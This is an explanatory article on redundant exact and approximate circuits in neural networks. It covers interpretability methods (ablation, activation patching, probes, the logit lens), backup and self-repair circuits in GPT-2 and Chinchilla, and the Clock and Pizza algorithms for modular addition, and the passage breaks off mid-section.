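# Redundant Circuits in Neural Networks: Exact and Approximate Algorithms for the Same Task

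## Background: circuits and how their outputs add up

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by making repeated small corrections on examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but not the method the trained network uses to answer a question, and nothing in the procedure limits the network to one method. A network trained on addition has only one output, but it may learn two mechanisms that each produce an answer. One adds any numbers correctly, while the other gets the size of the sum about right but often misses the last digit.

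An *exact algorithm* gives the right answer on every valid input of a task. An *approximate algorithm* is right on many inputs, often all the common ones, and wrong on an identifiable set of others. A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, and *redundant circuits* are two or more circuits in one network that can each produce the answer to the same task at least some of the time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations, look for these circuits, and redundancy has long made that harder. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss the others, which makes it hard to tell whether that pathway is sufficient or only one of several at work.

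### What a transformer computes

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after "So long and thanks for". The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it and runs again. An arithmetic problem can be posed the same way, with "5 + 7 =" as the context and "12" as one of the possible next tokens.

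The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original 2017 transformer). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*. Each layer has two kinds of component.

*Attention heads* move information from one position in the text to another. A head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The match between query and key therefore determines how much each position's value contributes to the information the head moves. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. CodeLlama-7b, a language model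 for programming with seven billion parameters, has 1,024 heads in total.

The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer) works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. The simplest such function turns negative values into zero. The neuron then contributes its own fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by the function's output.

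Neither sort of component replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream* and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. If h₀ is the starting vector and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add, the state after L layers is

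h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L).

A component's output stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, perhaps to free up space.

At the end the network multiplies the final vector by an *unembedding* matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities; in the form that lecture slides from the University of Illinois give, the probability of token k with logit zₖ is

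P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Because multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, the logit of each token is itself a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP neuron. We can therefore measure how much a given component adds to the logit of a given answer. Layer normalisation complicates this because it rescales the vector before it enters each component and again before the unembedding. Barez and colleagues note that, for any single input, this is close to multiplying all the contributions by a common factor, so the logit can still be split into contributions from each component.

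### Training, and what a good score leaves open

Training starts from random parameters. For each example, it measures the network's error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The usual measure of error, the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.27 gives a loss of 1.31. The loss for a passage of text is the sum of the losses for its tokens, because the probability of a sequence is a product of conditional probabilities, as Heintz (2026) points out in lecture slides on language models.

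The loss never quite reaches zero, so a network that already ranks the right token first can still lower its loss by raising that token's score further above the others. A second circuit that pushes the scores the same way therefore still reduces the loss, even when the first circuit alone would have ranked the right token first.

Many training runs add a charge on the parameters themselves, called *weight decay*. In its common form the procedure minimises

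loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared parameters),

where λ sets how heavy the charge is. In practice every parameter shrinks a little at each step unless the loss pushes back. A mechanism that produces the same logits from smaller parameters is then the cheaper one to keep.

Researchers hold some examples back from training to use as *test data*, because a network can fit its training examples by memorising them, which does not help it with new ones. High training accuracy with poor test accuracy usually indicates memorisation. In *grokking*, test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted the training examples. Training and test accuracy measure only the network's outputs, not the circuits that produce them. A network with 96% test accuracy might hold one approximate circuit, or an exact circuit that another circuit outweighs on the remaining 4% of inputs.

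### One algorithm, many circuits

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, or smaller units inside them, and its edges are the information flows between them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits from *features*, which are interpretable directions or patterns of activity that a single neuron seldom captures.

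An algorithm is more abstract than a circuit. An exact algorithm for closing parentheses in computer code keeps a count, adding one for each opening parenthesis and subtracting one for each closing one, then prints as many closing parentheses as the count requires. A network could hold that count in a single neuron or spread it over hundreds, and could compute it in layer 5 or in layer 20. Elhage and colleagues give a general reason for this freedom. If the whole residual stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, nearly all the network's parameters change but its behaviour stays the same. Infinitely many parameter settings therefore carry out the same computation. This means that an algorithm can't be recognised by looking for a particular neuron, and that a single network could carry out the same algorithm in two places.

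Different algorithms can also give the same answers on many inputs. A rule such as "after `print(str(` and a number, close two" agrees with the counter on every line of code nested exactly two levels deep, but the two give different answers when there is a third level. To learn which one a network uses, an experimenter has to find inputs on which they disagree.

### Four instruments

*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measuring how the network's output changes. If performance drops, the network depended on the component. If the output doesn't change, the component is *uninfluential* on those inputs. This may be because it does nothing, or because a redundant circuit produced the answer in its place.

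*Activation patching* makes a more specific change. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, say "3 + 4 =" and "3 + 5 =", copies one component's activity from the second run into the first, and lets the rest of the first run continue. The experimenter usually measures the effect using the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers. If the output shifts from 7 towards 8, the component carried information about the sum that later parts of the network use.

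A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity off the network's internal activations. For example, they might record the state after layer 10 on thousands of addition problems and fit a linear function that predicts the last digit of the sum. If the probe succeeds, the digit is recoverable at that point, but as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it. A flexible enough probe can also compute the answer itself from the raw inputs. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. The more accurately it learns those, the weaker the evidence from its success on the real labels.

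The *logit lens* applies the unembedding to an intermediate state, as if the network had stopped there. In a teaching example from Northeastern University, the prediction after "Miles Davis plays the" goes from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" to "trumpet" over successive layers. Researchers can also apply the logit lens to the output of a single head to see which tokens that head promotes. The method assumes that intermediate states use the format that the output step expects, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a learned correction for each layer. The correction is trained to match the network's final output, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can hide intermediate steps and make early states look more like the final answer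 than they are. This is a problem when researchers are looking for right answers that the output does not follow.

Probes and the logit lens read a model's computation without changing it, so they can't show what causes what. Ablation and patching can, because they alter the computation. A convincing case for a hidden correct computation therefore needs both a reading that shows the right answer is present and an intervention that shows what effect, if any, it has.

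### Two circuits and one output

Suppose a network has two circuits for the same task, one exact and one approximate, and on some input only two tokens, the right one and a wrong one, have logits high enough to matter. The exact circuit adds 3 to the right token's logit and nothing to the wrong one's. The approximate circuit adds 2 to the right token's logit and 6 to the wrong one's, because this is one of the inputs on which its procedure fails. The totals are 5 for the right token and 6 for the wrong one. Softmax gives the right token a probability of exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(6)), which is 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27, so the network's top prediction is wrong.

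Multiplying the exact circuit's output by 1.5 makes it add 4.5 instead of 3. The right token's total is then 6.5, against 6 for the other token, so the right token becomes more likely, with a probability of about 0.62. Any factor above 4/3 would be enough to put the right token ahead. The change makes an existing contribution larger without giving the network any new knowledge of the task.

| Condition | Right token | Wrong token | Probability of the right token |
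|---|---|---|---|
| Both circuits as trained | 5 | 6 | 0.27 |
| Exact circuit × 1.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 0.62 |
| Without the exact circuit | 2 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Without the approximate circuit | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |

A circuit is *outvoted* when it pushes the output towards its answer, but less strongly than others push towards a different one. The exact circuit is outvoted here, and the third row shows how easily an experimenter could miss its influence. Without it, the network prints the same wrong token as before, so anyone who records only the printed answer will conclude that the circuit has no influence. An ablation study that measures the logits would detect the influence, because removing the circuit increases the right token's deficit from one point to four.

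Something similar happens in real models. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied language models that print the wrong number of closing parentheses. They found many components that each promote an answer, some reliably but most unreliably. They then multiplied the output of the reliable attention heads by 1.1 to 2.0. When they strengthened ten heads in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, its accuracy rose from 0% to about 100% on prompts that call for three or four closing parentheses.

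The example's arithmetic is simplified because it assumes that contributions add up. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their own method makes this assumption and may therefore miss mechanisms that suppress others. The final logits are a sum, but the terms are not independent, because later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input. If the approximate circuit sits above the exact one and uses its output, multiplying the 3 by 1.5 may change the 6 as well. Ameisen and colleagues get strictly additive effects between features only by fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on one particular prompt. They then check the result by perturbing the real model. Rai and colleagues ran into the problem in GPT-2 Medium. Strengthening ten well-chosen heads brought accuracy to about 100%, but when they also strengthened five heads that matter for the task but affect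 the output only through later components, accuracy fell to 4%.

Because layers run in sequence, a later component can also cancel the exact circuit's contribution, which is a different failure from outvoting. If the later component reads that contribution and adds −3 to the right token's total, the final totals are 2 against 6, the same as if the exact circuit had never run. A logit lens placed between the two could still have shown the right answer ranked first. An answer cancelled this way is *overwritten*, and strengthening the exact circuit may not help, because the later component may cancel more.

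Three questions remain. The first is how a network comes to have several circuits for a task that one could handle. The second is what determines whether and when a *takeover* happens, in which control of the output passes from one circuit to another during training. The third is why a network gives a wrong answer when part of the network has computed the right one. Philosophers have also discussed this third question, and some hold that such errors leave the network's competence intact.

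## Redundant, complementary and backup circuits, and how to test for each

Two circuits that affect the same answer can be related in different ways, and the relation determines what happens when one of them goes wrong. Four cases are easy to confuse.

*Redundant* circuits each produce the whole answer, and both contribute to the output while the network runs normally. *Complementary* circuits each produce part of the answer, such as one digit, so neither is enough alone. A *backup* circuit can also produce the whole answer, but it contributes little or nothing until something disables the circuit that normally produces it. *Alternative* circuits are different circuits that can form for the same task in separate training runs, such as the Clock and Pizza methods for modular addition. Because they never add to the same logits, they cannot interfere with each other.

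Whether circuits count as redundant, complementary or backup depends on the task and the set of inputs. A circuit that computes the last digit of a sum gives the whole answer to "is the sum even?" but only part of the answer to "what is the sum?". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant modules, but they expect more redundancy when researchers examine a subtask or a narrow slice of the training data. Two circuits that look like duplicates on one kind of sentence may do different jobs on other inputs.

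### Claude's two paths for 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, can answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that determines its last digit. On the first path, features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate what amounts to one memorised entry in an addition table, for sums ending in 5. Late in the network, the two results combine to favour 95.

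The two paths are complementary, because neither computes the sum alone. The approximate path gives "near 92", which fits 89 and 94 as well as 95. The other path gives the exact last digit, which fits 5, 15 and 85 equally well. They are not an approximate and an exact algorithm for addition, since even an approximate algorithm would have to produce a particular sum and get it right on many inputs.

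Suppose the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, and the last digit is 5. Only 95 fits both. If the estimate were too high, say 96 to 105, the same last digit would give 105, which is wrong by exactly ten. We would have no particular reason to expect errors of that size from two complete but unreliable adders.

Anthropic's researchers tested the separation by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the feature for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path broke down while the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which was about the right size but had the wrong last digit. Reversing the size features on the input numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. The particular wrong answers don't support a strong interpretation. The 98 is what one would expect if the model had added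 9 to 9, but reversing the feature for the 9 gave 91, where 6 plus 6 would predict a final 2. Reversal is also harsher than removal because it pushes against a feature's usual effect.

The two-path description is also a simplification, because the detailed analysis separates a rough estimate of size from a more precise one. The two estimates may well overlap enough to be partly redundant. Asking Claude how it adds doesn't help, because its explanation is the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying.

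### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known example of backup circuits comes from the 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary". On sentences of this kind, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The researchers traced most of this behavior to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three *name-mover heads* then copy the remaining name to the output.

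To check whether they had missed any copies, Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name should come next but removes which name it should be. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now promoted the correct name directly. They called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the intervention. Of the others, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the repeated name and one had seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

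Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was *dropout*. This training method switches off random parts of the network at each step, which favors networks that still work when parts are missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a seven-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

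The DeepMind researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement also deprives later layers of useful input. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more after they disabled an earlier attention layer.

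For ablations in the middle of the network, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of that recovery can occur without a backup circuit, because late MLPs in this model often push the top token's logit down, and do so less when attention has pushed it up less. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the answer's logit and a later MLP subtracts 2.8, leaving 1.2. If an experimenter disables the attention layer, the MLP no longer subtracts anything. The total falls by 1.2 instead of 4, so 70% of the loss appears to have been repaired although no other component computed the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this *erasure*, and when they disabled attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation took this form. Evidence for a backup circuit requires a later component that increases its own push towards the answer, as attention layer 20 did.

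There is no settled explanation for why networks develop backups. McGrath and colleagues point out that the ablations never occur in normal use, so the parameters used for backups seem wasted. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components, which would make robustness useful while the network is learning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Rushing and Nanda that the amount of self-repair varies from input to input, which an average can hide.

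Backup circuits matter for the study of errors mainly because they can cause false positives. If a circuit produces the right answer only after an ablation, this is not evidence that the intact network had computed that answer.

### Removing one circuit and restoring one

Ablating two redundant circuits one at a time produces no change, because the remaining circuit still supplies the answer. Ablating both reveals that the network depends on them. Neuroscientists used the same test on mice in a 2016 experiment that Hu and colleagues describe. Briefly silencing a movement-planning area in one half of the brain disturbed the activity that precedes a movement, but the activity soon recovered. When the experimenters silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the planning period.

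Activation patching is a second method, and the direction of the patch determines what it tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *noising* from *denoising*. Noising puts activity from a corrupted input into a normal run to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts normal activity into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient.

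Redundant circuits behave like a logical OR, in which either input is enough, and complementary circuits behave like an AND, which needs both. Noising one branch of an OR changes nothing, while denoising one branch restores the answer. With an AND, noising one branch removes the answer, and denoising only one branch changes nothing. Denoising a backup circuit, by copying its activity from a normal run into a corrupted one, restores little because that activity contains little of the answer.

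| Relation between A and B | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Denoise A | Denoise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | No change | No change | Answer lost | Answer restored | Answer restored |
| Complementary | Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer lost | No change | No change |
| B is a backup for A | No change | No change | Answer lost | Answer restored | No change |

Real networks only approximate these patterns, because logits add up and the network outputs the token with the highest total. Suppose circuits A and B each add 3 to the right token's logit. If the strongest rival's logit is 2, either circuit alone is enough and the pair looks like an OR. If it is 4, both circuits are necessary and the pair looks like an AND. The same two circuits can therefore look redundant on easy inputs and complementary on hard ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that corrupting activity by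 setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input can produce different circuits for the same model and task.

Wang and colleagues turned the OR problem into a formal requirement. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) for that of a proposed circuit with everything outside it knocked out. The circuit is *faithful* if F(C) is close to F(M). It is *complete* if the two stay close after the same damage, which means that for every set K of components in the circuit

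|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. If a model contains two circuits joined by an OR, either one alone is faithful. But if K is the whole of the first circuit, nothing is left on one side of the comparison, while the model still has the second circuit and performs well. The proposed explanation fails the test, as it should.

Checking every set is hard because even 26 heads, taken as single units, give about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and their GPT-2 circuit did well on both. When they searched for damaging sets, they found some with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore not complete, although it was faithful, reaching 87% of the model's performance.

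### What a probe can read and what the network uses

A successful probe can suggest a second circuit where none is at work. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. In language models, how accurately a probe decodes a linguistic property is likewise a poor guide to how much that property matters to the model's behaviour. The same caution applies when a probe decodes the correct count from a model that outputs an incorrect one.

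Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for a gap of this kind in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fallen share they have not sold, than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett built 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled, and computed the average difference between the model's states at layer 18. The resulting direction also separated the two kinds of prompt on new examples. They then added or subtracted this direction in the model's state while the model chose how much to bet. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength, and the mean bet rose slightly whether they added or subtracted the direction.

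The experiment shows that the distinction between open and settled outcomes can be read from this direction, and that the direction doesn't control the model's bets. It can't show that the model makes no use of the distinction. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model outright whether an outcome was open or settled, its accuracy was near chance, and steering shifted its answers only a little. The model may use this information in some other form that steering along this direction barely affects. The model's betting also never followed the human pattern, so steering had little to change.

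Interventions can mislead in the opposite way, by producing an effect through a pathway the network does not normally use. The problem arises with *subspace patching*, which changes a component's activity along one direction and leaves the rest alone. Makelov and colleagues raised it in 2023, using the term *dormant pathways*.

A component with two output numbers, c and d, shows how this illusion can arise. Let c be +1 when the right answer is even and −1 when it is odd. Later layers read only d, which is 0 on every normal input, so the component contributes nothing to the task. Suppose an experimenter patches along the diagonal, replacing the sum c + d with its value from another run and leaving the difference c − d unchanged. The original run has c = −1 and d = 0, and the other run has c = +1 and d = 0. After the patch, the sum is +1 and the difference is still −1, so c becomes 0 and d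 becomes 1. Later layers respond to the change in d, so the diagonal appears to be where the network stores and uses the distinction between even and odd. Copying the whole component would have given c = +1 and d = 0, with no effect on the output, so comparing the partial patch with the full one exposes the illusion in this case.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 to defend distributed alignment search, a method that uses training to find directions matching the variables of a proposed algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports one of their arguments, that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute settled once each side states what it wants from an explanation.

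That seems right if the aim is control. It doesn't help much in determining whether a network had computed the right answer but didn't output it, because switching on a dormant pathway could produce the right answer even if the network had no working circuit before. This objection applies less to multiplying a head's whole output by a constant, as Rai and colleagues did with parentheses. Scaling enlarges a contribution the head already makes without adding a new direction to its output, although later layers may still behave oddly because of the output's unusual size.

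### How many circuits fit one behaviour

An experimenter who avoids all these traps may find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour perfectly, but many other parts may do the same. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on exclusive or (XOR), a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible subnetwork alone. Of these, 85 reproduced the function perfectly, and each of the 85 had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as a system of logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

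Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data determine its parameters uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuit explanations are not identifiable under current criteria. The 85 circuits in their XOR network are not necessarily redundant, though, because the network has only six hidden neurons and most of the circuits must overlap heavily. Adding a single harmless connection to a working subnetwork also makes it count as a new circuit. To show redundancy, a researcher needs circuits that are largely separate and that each contribute to the output of the intact network.

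Algorithms for XOR are also unusually hard to tell apart, because XOR has only four input combinations and every correct algorithm gives the same answer on all of them.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when these equivalent circuits appear in small networks. Wider hidden layers produced significantly more of them, while training methods that encourage sparse connections had only a weak relation to uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more equivalent circuits, so the number of circuits is a poor measure of the number of mechanisms.

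Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in language models. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should predict D. To find the circuits, they used an automated method that starts with all the connections and deletes those whose removal has the least effect. They ran it on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The words in the sequences came either from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture that followed the words' natural frequencies. The 75 resulting circuits looked different from one another, and those for rare words were systematically larger. These differences alone could suggest that the models copy rare words by a special mechanism.

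The functional tests did not support that inference. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in every model with more than 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same group of words gave different circuits.

Redundant routes would produce this result. When two routes each suffice, the method can delete the first without any loss, but it must then keep the second. A small change in the examples can reverse the order of deletion and so leave a different circuit. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in the six models where ablation had confirmed separate components for the two rules. They could still have missed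 small advantages, or specialisation inside a single component.

A common evaluation shortcut had helped to hide all this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the method selected. In these experiments, the shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Circuits tested on the network's mistakes

Most of these tests measure how well a circuit reproduces a network's successes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined whether circuits also reproduce its mistakes. On the GPT-2 task with two names, they tested the hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues and several circuits found by automated methods. When they replaced everything outside each circuit with averages, the circuits matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4%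 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-built circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

The test allowed only two answers, so a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right name. The hand-built circuit was therefore right on nearly 85% of the prompts where the whole model was wrong. It looks like a *latent circuit*, one that computes the right answer even though the network outputs a wrong one.

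Circuits might reproduce errors less reliably than correct answers because errors are rare on this task, so few are included when searching for a circuit. But on science questions where 38.4% of the examples were errors, a small circuit for a Gemma model kept 80.3% of the right choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Small margins could also explain the gap, since the model tends to choose wrong answers narrowly and any disturbance can change them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equal margins, several gaps on science questions shrank, and one reversed for a Llama circuit. The gap remained on the two-name task in every setting they tried, but one automatically found circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

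Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing components. They added 63 combinations of an attention head and a position to the hand-built circuit and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size and a simple bias towards the repeated name both did worse, so specific components outside the hand-built circuit were helping to produce specific mistakes.

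Some errors come from the model's own procedure. The one that Wang and colleagues found is approximate because it relies on only one name appearing twice. When they inserted a sentence that repeated the other name as well, such as "Mary had a good day", the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of the name that was already repeated did not cause a similar increase.

Zhang and colleagues traced errors that the model made when heads outside the isolated circuit were restored. In one, the restored heads changed the queries of the circuit's own heads, and the model output Courtney instead of Sara. In another, they made a name mover retrieve less of the right name, Katie, while a head that suppresses names retrieved more of it. The restored heads changed the computation inside the circuit rather than just overriding its answer, so getting "Katie" right in isolation is not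 evidence that the circuit did so in the intact network.

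## Modular addition: exact and approximate methods side by side

In a small network trained on a single arithmetic task, researchers can often write down the formula that a circuit computes and use it to predict which inputs the circuit will get wrong. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the clock starts again after 12. The sum a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11.

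The network receives a and b and must give the highest logit to the correct one of p possible answers. For p = 59 there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs, so experimenters can check all of them.

### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer solved the task for p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, and after a long period of memorisation it answered nearly all the others correctly. Its method, now known as the *Clock* algorithm, treats numbers as angles.

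For a whole number k, called the *frequency*, let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the point at angle wa on a circle, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa). Counting from 0 to p goes round the circle k times. Adding the angles wa and wb therefore adds a and b modulo p, because a + b and a + b − p correspond to the same point.

The network works with coordinates, not angles, so it needs two trigonometric identities to add them:

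cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Each candidate answer c has its own point (cos wc, sin wc) in the output weights. The network multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives c the logit

cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c)).

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and, if p is prime, is less than 1 for every other c. One frequency is therefore enough, in principle, to rank the right answer first on every input, which makes the Clock an exact algorithm.

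The right answer's lead is tiny, however. At p = 59 and frequency 1, the right answer gets a logit of 1, while answers that are one too high or one too low get cos(2π/59), or about 0.994. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come this close. At frequency 17, they are the answers that are off by seven, because 7 × 17 is one more than two full turns of 59. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the trade-off as one between a flat peak and several false ones.

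Networks get a clearer lead by adding several frequencies together:

logit(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c)),

where αₖ is the weight of frequency k. Every cosine peaks at the right answer, but their close rivals differ. With frequencies 3, 15 and 17 at equal weight, the right answer totals 3 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 20, totals 1.94. The lead grows from 0.006 to 1.06.

Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula explained 95% of the variance in its logits, and the test loss fell when they replaced the real logits with the formula's. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

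### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock's identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this because its weights depend on the input and multiply the values it moves. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with fixed attention weights, so the network could only add the two embeddings before passing them to the MLP. These networks also solved the task, but with the *Pizza* algorithm, which uses the inside of the circle as well as its edge.

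It starts with the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, whose coordinates are

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, at angle w(a+b)/2. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, so finding the slice gives the sum.

The angle of the line is only half the angle the network needs, so the MLP has to double it. Zhong and colleagues show that it can do so with absolute values, since

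|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

to within about 0.17 for every t. Two ReLU neurons, which turn negative values into zero, can produce an absolute value between them: one passes on x when it is positive and the other passes on −x. The same trick with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives sin 2t. Comparing the result with each candidate's point gives

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor is the same for every c, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it shrinks all the differences between logits. If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre and the factor is zero. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) all have this midpoint, although their sums differ.

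When p is odd, no pair is exactly opposite, so the formula would rank the right answer first if the network computed it perfectly. Real networks approximate it, and on nearly opposite pairs their errors are larger than the right answer's lead. A single Pizza is therefore an approximate algorithm in practice. Zhong and colleagues also prove that any weighted sum of the four coordinates that gives a and b the same weights contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2), so a network that begins by adding the embeddings has this weakness at each individual frequency.

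Trained networks double the angle more accurately than the two-term formula does. One of Zhong and colleagues' models used 44 hidden units for a single circle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling only by running the MLP on every input. The paper explains the doubling as numerical integration. Each neuron measures the midpoint along its own direction, and when the directions are spread evenly round the circle, the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs approaches an integral exactly proportional to cos 2t.

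In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in two-layer networks with 512 neurons, trained with p = 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, and its output angle was twice its input angle. The researchers prove that the noise and bias in individual neurons' signals largely cancel when the neurons' directions are balanced and the network covers all the frequencies. The network thus averages out errors both among neurons at the same frequency and across frequencies.

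### How a second frequency corrects the first

When p = 59, a = 40 and b = 11, the difference a − b is 29. At frequency 1 the two points are 177 degrees apart, and the factor is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.027. The right answer, 51, leads 50 and 52 by only 0.00015. At frequency 2 the angle between the points doubles to 58/59 of a full turn, so they almost coincide, and the factor is |cos(58π/59)|, or about 0.999.

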